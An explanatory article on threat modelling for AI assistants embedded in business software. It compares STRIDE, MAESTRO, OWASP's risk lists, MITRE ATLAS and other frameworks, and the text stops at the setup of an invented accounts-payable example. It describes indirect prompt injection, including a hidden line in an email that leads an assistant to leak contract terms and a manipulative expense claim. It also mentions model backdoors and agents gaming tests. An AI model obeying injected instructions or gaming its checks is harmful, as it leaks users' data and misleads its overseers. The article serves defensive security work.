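# Layered threat modelling for AI assistants in enterprise software

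## Threat modelling and the AI assistant inside business software

Threat modelling is the practice of examining a software system to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it, preferably while the design can still change. Companies now apply it to AI assistants in business software. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. They work inside email, documents or customer records, where they read company data and may act through the software's own functions. Because an assistant has many parts, often from several suppliers, some security specialists divide it into architectural layers and look for threats within and between them. The best-known framework of this kind is MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The layered frameworks grew out of methods that engineers devised for ordinary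 software.

### The four questions

Most current methods are based on four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who previously worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024) explains their exact wording in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

A team answers "What are we working on?" by describing the system, usually with a sketch. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. "What can go wrong?" avoids the word "threat", so that people without security training can answer and nobody argues over definitions.

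To answer "What are we going to do about it?", the team decides whether to reduce the risk with a control (a measure that makes the threat less likely or less harmful), eliminate it, transfer it to somebody else or accept it. Sometimes the answer is to drop a feature. Shostack gives the example of a signup process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company never uses the pictures again, and securing them is a heavy burden.

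The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check on whether the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. Shostack now also uses it to ask whether the exercise was worth the time and whether, over the years, penetration tests and incident reports show fewer or milder problems.

He argues that each team is best able to deal with threats to the part it is working on. Ideally, the teams would also work together to find threats to the whole system, but he is wary of widening the scope further and further, because people can act on a smaller share of the threats they find as it grows. Layered frameworks instead assume that some of the worst threats to an AI assistant run across parts that different teams own.

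### An ordinary website

Engineers commonly describe a system with a data flow diagram. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards consortium's security group, uses symbols for people or organisations outside the system, running processes, data stores, data objects such as certificates, and the flows between them. Lines across the flows mark trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts that different authorities control. The guide leaves attackers out of the diagram, on the grounds that a team can describe its own system completely but can never foresee every attacker.

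Suppose a company runs a website where employees file expense claims. The diagram shows an employee, a manager who approves claims, their browsers, a web server and a database. A trust boundary lies between the browsers and the server because the company controls the server, but anyone may control what a browser sends. The server should check everything a browser sends before accepting it.

The team can then search for threats with STRIDE, a set of six categories that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft in 1999. The team checks each element of the diagram, or each interaction between elements, against these categories. Beyer (2026) explains in *TRACE* that each category is the violation of a property the system should have.

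| STRIDE category | Property at stake | Threat to the expenses site | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fake site imitates the real one and collects passwords | Certificates that identify the real server |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody alters the amount of a claim in transit | A cryptographic check on each message |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A manager denies having approved a claim | A log of approvals that managers cannot edit |
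| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads bank details | Encryption of the connection |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests blocks the site at the end of the month | A limit on requests per user |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An employee sends the approval command reserved for managers | A check of the sender's role on the server |

The responses to spoofing, tampering and disclosure are those W3C gives for the web in general. The method works well on a site like this largely because these responses are mature and mostly cheap.

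STRIDE has known weaknesses. Beyer, who proposes a rival method, notes that the number of threats grows rapidly with larger diagrams, that the result depends on the quality of the diagram, and that the categories aren't ranked. Microsoft's companion scoring scheme, DREAD, fell from favour because it was seen as too subjective. Beyer adds that the categories leave out who the actor is and whether the action was authorised. This gap is tolerable for the expenses site because most of the threats in the table involve somebody doing what the rules forbid. It matters more for an assistant, which can do harm even when every permission check passes.

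### The parts of an embedded assistant

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines a language-model system as a set of software components around a model, such as a user interface, databases and modules that process input and output. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, is one example. Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* divides it into four parts: the user experience, an orchestrator, knowledge and skills, and the underlying model. A threat model needs a somewhat finer division, because permissions, memory and logs fail in different ways.

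The user interface is typically a chat pane beside a document or an inbox. The orchestrating code behind it is conventional software that takes in the request, determines what further information the task needs, fetches it and exchanges text with the language model. The model only receives and returns text. It cannot directly access the mailbox or the database, so the orchestrating code must supply anything it uses from today's emails.

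Retrieval supplies that material by searching the company's emails, documents, chats and calendars. Many systems keep an index that stores each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, and Microsoft calls the step that adds retrieved material to a user's prompt "grounding".

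Connectors let the assistant read from other applications or act on them. Its reach depends on delegated permissions, the access rights it uses on behalf of its user. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* explains that Copilot inherits its user's permissions. Some assistants also have a memory, which carries facts or summaries into later conversations. Logs record requests and the files involved, and administrators depend on them to reconstruct an incident.

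Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* gives an example of a request that involves most of these parts. A user asks Copilot to open a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking program, for the changes that a colleague named Jim described in his latest email, and to make it due by the next maintenance date. An assistant of this general design would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The user types the request in the chat pane, and the interface passes it to the orchestrating code together with the user's identity.
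2. The orchestrating code searches the mailbox for Jim's email and the calendar for the maintenance date, with the user's permissions. From memory it may add that this user files such tickets under a particular project.
3. It joins everything into one long text: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available functions, the request, the email and the calendar entry.
4. The model returns text that names a function, "create ticket", and fills in a title, a description and a date.
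5. The orchestrating code checks the format, perhaps asks the user to confirm, and calls Jira through the connector. The call carries the user's rights, so Jira accepts it.
6. The interface displays a confirmation, and the logs record the exchange.

Much of this is ordinary software, and Moia and colleagues stress that language-model systems inherit the threats of other applications. They cite a case in which a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. STRIDE still works for such threats. It also reveals a less obvious repudiation threat in step 5. Unless the connector marks the call as the assistant's, Jira's records will show that the user created the ticket, and nobody can later tell whether the user or the assistant did.

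### What the language model changes

In step 3, the developer's instructions and Jim's email ended up in the same text. Web programs can have a similar problem called SQL injection, named after the language used for database queries. An attacker types database commands into a form, a poorly written program pastes them into its query, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the program send the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

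Language models have no such remedy. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models do not enforce a security boundary inside a prompt. In remarks published in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he warned that developers may never fully close this class of weakness and said defenders should work on reducing its impact.

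Earlier advice was more hopeful. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) applied Shostack's questions, STRIDE and DREAD to a small web application that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the paper's defences is to put delimiters, such as quotation marks or XML tags, around outside content, which is supposed to force the model to treat that content as data. Delimiters may well make an attack less likely to succeed, but they are only more text in the same prompt. If David C is right about how models work, a threat model should not draw a trust boundary there.

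This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, such as an email or a document, and the assistant follows them. Unlike in direct prompt injection, where the attacker types into the assistant, the attacker needs no access to it, and sending an email can be enough. Suppose Jim's message had contained an invisibly formatted line telling the assistant to put the terms of the latest contract in the ticket's description. The model might have requested the contract through the orchestrating code and copied the terms into the description, where everyone with access to the ticket could read them. Microsoft has already had to fix a flaw in Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that a crafted email could exploit.

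A conventional diagram can easily miss this threat. Strangers write much of what a mailbox holds, but the mailbox is a data store on the company's own servers, so it lies inside the trust boundary and a flow from it to the orchestrating code looks safe. For an assistant, the diagram has to record who could have written each piece of text that reaches the model, as well as where the text is stored.

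Models also behave differently from one run to the next. They usually pick each word at random from among the likely ones, and Microsoft points out that their outputs can change when the supplier updates or retrains them. A test showing that employees cannot approve their own expense claims holds until somebody changes the code or its settings, but a test in which the assistant ignores a planted instruction shows only that it did so once. The team has to keep asking "Did we do a good job?" about an assistant, because it must repeat the test many times, report how often the assistant passes, and do so again after each model update.

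An assistant can find and combine everything its user may read, including files the user has forgotten or never knew about. In one Microsoft example, an employee changes departments but keeps access to the old department's data, which Copilot can then include in its answers. In another, a salesperson extracts thousands of customer records through the assistant. If the salesperson is allowed to read each record, no permission check fails, and the only warning is the unusual volume of queries.

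Beyer distinguishes authorisation, which concerns whether an action can succeed, from authority, which concerns what an actor can cause with the rights it already has. He had administrators and other privileged people in mind, but the distinction applies at least as well to assistants, because an injected instruction lets a stranger use the user's authority. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises treating language models as "confusable deputies" and designing systems that limit what a compromised output can do.

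### Lists of risks and attack techniques

Teams that model threats to an assistant usually start from existing work. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a volunteer community known mainly for its work on web security. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ranking in the current edition, from 2026. Prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving the assistant more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Next are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) and misinformation. The last three are hidden context exposure, where users or attackers read instructions not meant for them; weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the technology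 behind retrieval and memory; and improper output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it.

The ten categories are the same as in the 2025 edition, apart from one that was renamed, but Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that eight have changed places. Excessive agency rose to third as developers gave models more tools. The ranking is also better supported than before, because contributors tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents, according to the list's founder, Steve Wilson (OWASP, 2026). The order is still a rough guide to priorities, since any such record leaves out incidents that nobody notices or publishes. It also covers all language-model applications, whether or not they use company data.

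MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base that approaches threats from the attacker's side. It covers tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve, such as initial access or exfiltration of data), techniques for achieving them, countermeasures and case studies. The May 2026 version held 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of the data file from MITRE (2026). These numbers change quickly because MITRE now issues monthly updates. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies, and a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones. The US standards agency, NIST, is revising a related catalogue, its taxonomy of attacks. It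 released a draft on November 9, 2026 that concentrates on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

These catalogues give people a shared vocabulary, which is valuable. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's assessment, reports that teams without one often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. Even so, a catalogue covers only part of Shostack's framework. It offers possible answers to "What can go wrong?" and general suggestions for what to do, but it doesn't describe the system at hand or check the work. Beyer makes the same point about ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of general cyberattacks, which records how known attackers operate against deployed systems but not what a particular system must protect.

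"Excessive agency" is a reasonable concern for any assistant with connectors. Whether it applies in the Jira example depends on whether the connector can also delete tickets or change who may read them, whether the user has to confirm each call, and who can read the project that receives the ticket. Weaknesses in embeddings matter only if the retrieval index or the memory uses embeddings. Copying all ten risks into a spreadsheet without settling such points does not help a team decide what to fix. W3C's editors warn against huge tables of threats that readers cannot absorb. They ask instead for a small, ordered selection in which each threat refers to named elements of the diagram and comes with a response.

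## How layered frameworks divide the system

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Ken Huang, a consultant who co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's working groups on AI safety, presented it in February 2025 in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025). It is a method for AI agents, meaning systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. An embedded assistant fits this description once it can act through connectors.

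Huang took the seven layers from his earlier architecture of the AI agent industry, which runs from the models at the bottom to the market where users find agents at the top. He lists typical threats for each layer, fifty in all. A team adapts the lists to its own system, then looks for threats that cross layers. Because the architecture covers an entire industry, some of the listed threats, such as fake reviews in an agent marketplace, have little to do with an assistant inside an email program.

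### The seven layers

Layer 1 is the foundation model. In the Jira request, this is the language model that receives the joined text and returns the words "create ticket". The threats Huang lists include adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make the model make errors; backdoors, which change its behaviour when somebody activates a hidden trigger; and model stealing, in which an attacker reconstructs the model from its answers to many queries. Stealing mainly hurts the model's supplier, but adversarial examples and backdoors can cause an assistant to harm the company that uses it.

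Data operations, layer 2, covers the storage and preparation of data for the model. It includes an assistant's retrieval index and memory, and the emails and documents it searches. Attackers may steal this data, tamper with it or compromise the retrieval process so that it delivers malicious content. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from the security firm Bishop Fox, describes an agent that books company flights. When somebody inserts text into a vendor file or policy document, the agent favours the wrong airline or wrongly treats a trip as approved by a manager. Huang defines data poisoning as the corruption of training data, but this attack requires no retraining.

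Layer 3, agent frameworks, contains the orchestrating code and the software libraries it uses. Typical threats are malicious code in a library and inputs that the framework fails to check, which may let an attacker run commands. The booking agent relies on an open-source library to interpret prompts and query the airlines. An attacker who has compromised that library may be able to run their own code on the agent's server.

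Layer 4, deployment and infrastructure, covers the servers and cloud services the system runs on. Companies often run such software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Huang's list of threats includes malicious code in the images from which containers start, tampering with the scripts that set up servers, and lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised machine to reach others. In Bishop Fox's example, an intruder on the agent's cloud machine finds the keys to the airlines' booking interfaces and buys tickets directly. This attack doesn't involve the model, so defences against prompt injection wouldn't stop it.

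Layer 5, evaluation and observability, consists of tests, logs and monitoring dashboards. An attacker can feed false data into the monitoring to hide an incident, or rig a test so that a bad agent scores well. Logs can also leak, and because users type confidential information into their requests, an assistant's logs may deserve the same protection as the mailbox.

Layer 6, security and compliance, applies to all the other layers. For an assistant, it includes access rules, filters that stop confidential data from leaving the company, and policies on how long to keep records. Huang assumes that companies will also use AI agents as security tools, and all seven threats on his list concern those agents, such as attackers poisoning their data, evading them or taking them over. None covers an assistant that has too many permissions. Bishop Fox fills this gap with the example of a booking agent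 that can alter approvals it should only be able to read.

Layer 7, the top layer, is the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users, business applications and one another. It includes the chat pane, the connectors and Jira itself. This layer has thirteen listed threats, the most of any layer. Several fit an embedded assistant well, including tool misuse, manipulation of the agent's goals, and repudiation. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as when Bishop Fox imagines the booking agent choosing the wrong San Jose, or the right day in a later year because the fare is lower.

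None of the fifty threats is named prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first. Huang mentions it separately, as a danger to chatbots that accept free conversation, and describes only an attacker who types into the chatbot. A team can still find indirect injection through related entries. The hidden line in Jim's email resembles a compromised retrieval process in layer 2, an adversarial example in layer 1, and goal manipulation in layer 7. But a team that works through the lists mechanically may record the same attack three times, or miss it if it reads each entry narrowly. Choosing a layer takes judgement even for experienced analysts, and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payments protocol, sets its own rules for choosing one.

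### Threats that cross layers

In Huang's main example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker exploits a weakness in the container infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent. The attacker then writes malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). The model is trained on that data at its next update, which compromises the model itself (layer 1).

The example shows how separate reviews can miss an attack. The container team may judge the weakness by what an intruder could do on one machine. The data store team may trust anything written from the agent's account, and the team training the model may trust the data store. The attack depends on all three judgements, each of which is reasonable on its own.

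Its last step requires a model that learns from the company's data. A company that rents a model usually has no such training process, so the chain would stop at layer 2. A poisoned document or false memory can still mislead the assistant the next time the assistant retrieves it. An injected email is a better example for an embedded assistant. The text arrives in the mailbox (layer 2), the model follows it (layer 1), the orchestrating code carries out the resulting call (layer 3), and the contract terms end up in Jira (layer 7), all without a break-in.

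Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat:

- supply chain attacks, in which a compromised component in one layer affects others
- lateral movement from one layer to another
- privilege escalation, where an attacker or agent gains rights in one layer and uses them elsewhere
- data leakage, where one layer exposes another layer's sensitive data
- goal misalignment cascades, in which one agent's corrupted goal spreads to other agents

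He advises teams to analyse how the layers interact but doesn't explain how to choose among the possible paths. Seven layers allow 42 ordered pairs and 210 ordered chains of three, and the container attack is one of those chains. A team needs a data flow diagram to see which layers actually exchange data or commands. Analysing interactions between layers seems to be the most valuable part of MAESTRO for an assistant, and it still requires this older technique.

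### The ten-layer draft

The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* on June 22, 2026. Its page for the paper is labelled "Open Peer Review", so it is best to treat this version as a draft whose details may change.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) sets out an architecture of ten layers in three operational domains. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge. Layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. Some layers span the system to handle governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. The Alliance describes these as a central "Trust Control Plane", which is meant to build security into an agent from the start.

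The reason for the change is what the Alliance calls "Agency Risk". It argues that a compromised agent acts like an insider, with legitimate credentials and access to important business functions. This fits an embedded assistant better than much of the first version does, because delegated permissions are among the assistant's most important security features, and Huang's 2025 lists treated identity mainly as something an attacker might forge or steal. Monitoring also makes more sense as a cross-cutting matter, since anyone reconstructing an incident needs records from the mailbox, the orchestrating code and the connector.

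Companies that have tagged their threats by layer will have to convert those tags to the draft's new numbering. In an existing threat model, "layer 4" means servers and containers, but in the draft it falls under agency, environment and execution. The seven-layer version remains in use for now, for example in *Beyond the Mandate*, from August 2026.

### OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems

OWASP published its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* in April 2025, about eleven weeks after MAESTRO appeared. The guide covers systems in which several agents coordinate to reach shared or separate goals. It applies OWASP's existing taxonomy of AI agent threats to these systems, with MAESTRO's layers as the structure. The taxonomy supplies threats, such as memory poisoning or tool misuse, and the analyst uses the layers to decide where to look for them.

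*Navigating the Labyrinth*, Hacker Noob Tips' summary of the guide, wrongly credits MAESTRO to OWASP. It is more useful on four traits that make threats to agents worse: unpredictable output, autonomy, the difficulty of managing agents' identities, and communication between agents. Only the last requires more than one agent. A single assistant that approves expense claims, for example, can accept a claim one day and reject an identical one the next because its output is unpredictable.

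agentic-threat-modeling's *Overview* introduces a public playbook derived from the guide. It recommends MAESTRO for most systems with tools, memory or autonomy, and considers it probably excessive for a single call to a model that has none of these. By that standard, almost any assistant that searches company data and acts on it qualifies.

The playbook also shows how a threat list grows when people go through a system layer by layer. OWASP's taxonomy has fifteen basic threats, and agentic-threat-modeling's *Threat Taxonomy* adds thirty more, arranged by layer. Some are specific and useful, such as "semantic drift", in which changes in the embeddings quietly alter which documents a search returns. Others overlap. There are separate entries for an agent that loops endlessly and uses up resources, agents that call one another without end, and an agent that exceeds its budget without malicious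 intent, although OWASP's original fifteen already included resource overload. The number of threats on a list is therefore a poor measure of how much a method has found.

A longer list can also have gaps. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed seventeen further classes of threat. They judged that the guide left out ten of these and partly covered the other seven. The missing classes include unsafe delegation, in which an agent meant to check another agent's work inherits the power to do that work itself, and metric overfitting, in which agents learn to satisfy a test without doing the task.

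Most of Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's examples need several agents and so matter less for a single assistant. One that still applies involves a security filter that rewrites a user's question before it reaches the database and drops a subtle part of the context, so the database returns wrong or sensitive data. Huang's layer 6 would prompt a team to ask how an attacker might evade or compromise the filter, but not obviously what the filter breaks when it works as intended. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt derived their classes from research and anticipation, and did not measure how often such failures occur in deployed products.

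### MAAIS: layers of controls

Other authors draw the layers differently. Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, propose the Multilayer Agentic AI Security framework, or MAAIS, for security and engineering teams in large companies. It too has seven layers:

1. infrastructure security
2. data security
3. model security
4. agent execution and control
5. accountability and trustworthiness
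6. user and access management
7. monitoring and audit

The first four layers resemble parts of MAESTRO, but Arora and Hastings fill their layers with controls, while Huang fills his with threats. The agent execution and control layer, for example, contains sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach), rules on the agent's behaviour, checks while it runs, and secure links to tools. Of Shostack's four questions, MAESTRO mostly helps answer "What can go wrong?" and MAAIS "What are we going to do about it?"

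MAAIS adds accountability to the three traditional aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A company should be able to tell who is responsible for what an agent decides and does. The Jira ticket that the assistant created but that appears to come from the user would violate this aim even if its contents were correct. User and access management has its own layer, so a team that follows MAAIS is less likely to overlook excessive permissions than one that relies on Huang's lists. However, MAAIS has no layer for the world outside the agent, and connectors appear only as one item under execution and control.

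To test the framework, Arora and Hastings matched its layers against twelve of the attacker tactics in MITRE's ATLAS. They assigned every tactic to at least one layer. For instance, they assigned exfiltration to data security and infrastructure security, and initial access to infrastructure security and to user and access management. They call the exercise preliminary but conclude that it helps confirm that the design effectively addresses attackers' tactics.

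This conclusion goes too far. The table shows only that a defence against each tactic could fit under one of the framework's headings, which is true of almost any broad set of controls. The study included no attacks, so the table doesn't show that the controls work. It also covers only twelve tactics, all long-standing ones in ATT&CK, the catalogue of general cyberattacks, while ATLAS had sixteen by May 2026. The model security layer appears only once, beside the evasion of defences. Attacks specific to language models, such as prompt injection, are techniques within the tactics, so a table of tactics can't show whether the framework deals with them.

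### The argument over layers

Huang reviews six older methods, including STRIDE, and finds that none deals adequately with machine-learning attacks, agent autonomy or interactions between agents. Some of these gaps are stronger reasons than others for dividing a system into layers.

Huang's point about machine-learning attacks is overstated in principle, because STRIDE's categories describe the effect of an attack, whatever the technique. Poisoning training data is a form of tampering, and stealing a model is a form of information disclosure. But his point holds in practice, because an engineer who has never heard of data poisoning won't think of it on reading the word "tampering". A list of AI attacks solves this problem, with or without layers. *ASTRIDE* (2025), for example, keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting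 point if its users add categories or adapt the existing ones.

The complaint about autonomy is stronger. Huang's example is a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains. The booking agent that buys a ticket to the wrong San Jose is a milder case. It used valid permissions, nobody altered a message, and the purchase is in the log. An analyst using STRIDE would probably miss the error, because STRIDE covers violations of security properties. Dividing the system into layers doesn't reveal it either. Bishop Fox lists it under the agent ecosystem, although the mistake arises when the model interprets the request. An analyst can find it with any method by asking what the assistant might do with its authority.

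The main argument for layers is that they help reveal threats arising from interactions between components. These interactions matter even in a single assistant, where collusion between agents is not a concern. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool that uses a variant of STRIDE to scan code for threats. The tool flagged a database query as a possible SQL injection but did not detect that the query's contents came from a model's tool call, which in turn came from user input that had crossed three trust boundaries unchecked. After the developers added MAESTRO's classification, the tool took such connections into account.

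That is a real improvement, but the comparison is between two versions of one tool. The missing fact was where the data came from, which the Alliance describes in terms of trust boundaries, a central part of ordinary data flow diagrams. Someone who drew the diagram carefully and followed the user's input through it could have found the same path. The example is clearer support for tracing data through the model than for using seven layers. Comparison tests can show whether teams using layers find more threats in practice.

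Bishop Fox takes a middle position. It argues that an AI agent fits awkwardly into STRIDE because the agent is at once a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor, but that STRIDE is enough when the agent behaves like an ordinary component. In Bishop Fox's simplest version of the booking system, the agent only passes requests to an internal database of employees and approved vendors, so replacing it with a conventional program would hardly change the threats. MAESTRO becomes useful when the agent gains access to outside services and approval procedures. For a large company, Bishop Fox would combine the two frameworks, because STRIDE adds the actors and trust boundaries that MAESTRO's layers leave out. The playbook derived from OWASP's guide also recommends using STRIDE first and then MAESTRO for a comprehensive assessment of an enterprise.

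This is sensible advice, but Bishop Fox misjudges when STRIDE alone is enough for an embedded assistant. Even an assistant that only searches and summarises email, and takes no action outside the company, reads text from strangers, which is what made Copilot's EchoLeak flaw exploitable. A better test is who can write the text that reaches the model. The internal database passes that test only if outsiders can't add text to it, but vendors often supply their own descriptions.

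Bishop Fox's combined model also shows how the two methods can describe the same problem twice. The booking agent has permission to change the approvals database. This is tampering under STRIDE and a layer 4 problem under MAESTRO, though another part of the same article places it in layer 6. The remedy in each case is to remove the permission. Using both methods gives a team two chances to notice the problem, but it takes more work and produces some duplicate entries.

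Shostack offers a shorter alternative. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, gives eight prompts for the parts of a system that involve a language model and keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole. The name is an acronym of the threats:

- **P**rompt injection
- **H**allucination, or output at odds with facts, mathematics or common sense
- **A**nthropomorphization, which means treating the model as a person with intentions
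- **N**on-explainability, when nobody can account for a decision
- **T**raining issues, such as poor or poisoned data
- **O**ver-reliance on the model
- **M**issing security engineering
- **B**iases

Shostack intends these as prompts rather than categories. The analyst moves from a general threat to a specific one without having to classify it, which avoids the arguments over layers. Asking "How could someone prompt inject?" leads the analyst to Jim's email, or to an expense claim that contains a story about a kind grandmother who always approved her employees' out-of-policy expenses. Shostack uses the expense claim to show how an attacker might get a language model that processes claims to pay for a stay at the Ritz.

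The prompts also cover risks involving the people around the model, such as anthropomorphization and over-reliance. Both matter for an assistant whose users confirm its actions, because a confirmation step offers little protection if users approve everything. Huang mentions over-reliance only as a possible result of misleading descriptions of what an agent can do.

PHANTOM-B is deliberately narrower in scope, leaving out threats to companies that train models and suggesting no controls. It gives less help once the injected instruction has left the model. The analyst must then use STRIDE to follow the tool call through the orchestrating code and the connector, and Huang's cross-layer step might have helped there. The "missing security engineering" category could cover almost anything, including excessive permissions.

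Shostack's criticism of MAESTRO is weak. In his table of competing methods, he rates the effort of learning it "very high" but marks its uniqueness and level of detail "not evaluated" because, he says, MAESTRO neither uses nor aligns with the Four Question Framework. Huang doesn't cite the four questions, but his steps largely follow them: describe the system, find threats, rank them, plan mitigations and keep monitoring. Shostack is also comparing his own method with its rivals. He may well be right that eight prompts are easier to learn than seven layers and fifty threats, but his ratings are opinions, and only studies with developers can settle the question.

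The best argument for layers may be that they force a team to say who runs each part of an assistant, since the parts come from different suppliers. None of these sources emphasises this argument. STRIDE has no category for a part that the team cannot see. The playbook warns that accountability for a harmful decision is spread over the model's provider, the framework's developer, the tool's author, the company that deploys the system and the user.

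### What a company can inspect when it rents the model

If a company writes its own assistant but rents the language model from a vendor over the internet, most of the seven layers are split between the two companies. The vendor's side of the service has its own data, servers, logs and policies, so the company lacks full control of more than just layer 1.

| Layer | What the company can inspect | What it must take on the vendor's word |
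|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model's behaviour in the company's own tests | Training data and any hidden triggers |
| 2. Data operations | Its own documents, retrieval index and memory | Whether the vendor keeps copies of prompts |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Its orchestrating code and open-source libraries | Software that the vendor runs around the model |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Its own servers and cloud settings | The servers of the vendor and the vendor's suppliers |
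| 5. Evaluation and observability | Its own logs and test results | What the vendor logs and who may read it |
| 6. Security and compliance | The permissions, filters and rules it sets | Whether the vendor keeps to its contract |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Which connectors are active and what they may do | The security of applications that others run |

A company that buys a finished assistant, such as Copilot, sees less of the system because the orchestrating code and the retrieval index also belong to the vendor. The company can still control its users' permissions, choose the connectors, read whatever logs the vendor provides and test the assistant from the outside.

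Testing is a limited substitute for inspection. Shostack points out that a caller cannot change a model's training data or remove its biases, but can test for the biases that matter and consider the quality of the data when choosing a model. Testing can reveal bias because bias shows up as a pattern over many answers. A backdoor is much harder to find, since the model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. Shostack cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Because these are so few among the enormous number of documents used in training, the vendor may not know about the backdoor either, and may give a false assurance in good faith.

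A case from autumn 2026 shows how far the dependence can extend. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used the company Fireworks AI to run some of the models behind its assistant. Criminals broke into Fireworks twice in October, the second time through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the exposed data included transcripts of customers' chats with its assistant. Notion had used the transcripts for a feature that shows customers how they use AI.

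Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts carried no label linking them to a person or company. The breach of contract matters more for a threat model. Fireworks had promised not to keep any data, but *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Notion learned only during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Fireworks was also slow to disclose the theft. On November 2 it told Notion that a small dataset had been stolen, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. On November 6 it said customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the full extent.

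The incident began in MAESTRO's infrastructure layer and exposed data collected for observability. A Notion customer could have filled in every layer for its own systems and still missed the attack, because the weak points lay with its supplier's supplier and with a cloud provider behind that. The layers would have helped only if the customer had asked who else held its chats and had recorded "the vendor keeps no data" as an assumption it could not check. It could then have asked what the chats would reveal if that assumption was false. Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or access keys they had pasted into the assistant. A rule against pasting them would have limited the damage whether or not Fireworks kept its promise.

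## The analysis step by step, with a worked example

MAESTRO has six steps, which Huang describes in one or two sentences each. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a public playbook that grew out of OWASP's guide, is far more detailed. It expands the steps into ten phases, which match the original six only roughly, and lists the documents a team should have at the end of each phase.

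| MAESTRO step | What goes in | What comes out | Related phases of the playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decompose the system | Design documents and people who know the system | A list of parts by layer, with the flows between them | 1 (business context), 2 (architecture), 4 (trust boundaries) |
| 2. Find threats in each layer | The parts and Huang's lists of typical threats | Threats specific to this system | 3 (threat actors), 5 (asset flows), 6 (threat identification) |
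| 3. Find cross-layer threats | The flows and the threats from each layer | Paths that run from one layer to another | 6 |
| 4. Assess risk | All the threats found so far | A ranked list | 6 |
| 5. Plan mitigation | The ranked list | Controls, each tied to a threat | 7 (mitigation planning) |
| 6. Implement and monitor | The plan | Working controls and a threat model that stays current | 8 (code validation), 9 (residual risk), 10 (documentation) |

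### An invented accounts-payable assistant

In this invented example, a furniture manufacturer runs its orders, stock and payments on an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a suite of business programs that share one database. The accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers, has an AI assistant inside that system. The assistant reads the invoices that suppliers email, searches the company's files for the matching contracts and orders, and drafts changes to suppliers' payment details when an invoice shows a new address or bank account. A clerk sees a short summary of each draft in the chat pane and clicks "accept" to save it. The manufacturer wrote the orchestrating code and rents the language model.

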